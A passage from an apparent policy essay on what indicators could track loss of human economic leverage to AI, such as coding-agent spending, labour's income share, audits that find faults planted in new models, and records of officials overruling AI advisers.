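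The most detailed data series available by late 2026 come from AI companies and describe their own staff. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62 percent from September. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. This comes close to measuring leverage, since it shows how many colleagues people think they could do without. But the question was hypothetical, and the respondents are some of the world's heaviest AI users, so their answers reveal little about nurses or bus drivers.

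Labour's share of national income has a much longer record. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out, though AI might not be the only cause. Someone would still need to decide in advance how large a fall should trigger action. If the share fell by two points a year and funders waited until it reached 55 percent to act, it would be down to 45 percent by the time a law that took five years to pass was in place.

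Effort could also move in the other direction for good reasons. If auditors began to miss more of the faults that researchers plant in new models, oversight would need more people, regardless of what was happening to wages. If auditors reliably found nearly all the planted faults for several generations of models, some of the money for oversight could go to protecting leverage instead.

Governments could start collecting these figures cheaply, and later AI can't do this job for them. If nobody records how often officials overrule their AI advisers in 2026, no system in 2035 will be able to work it out.
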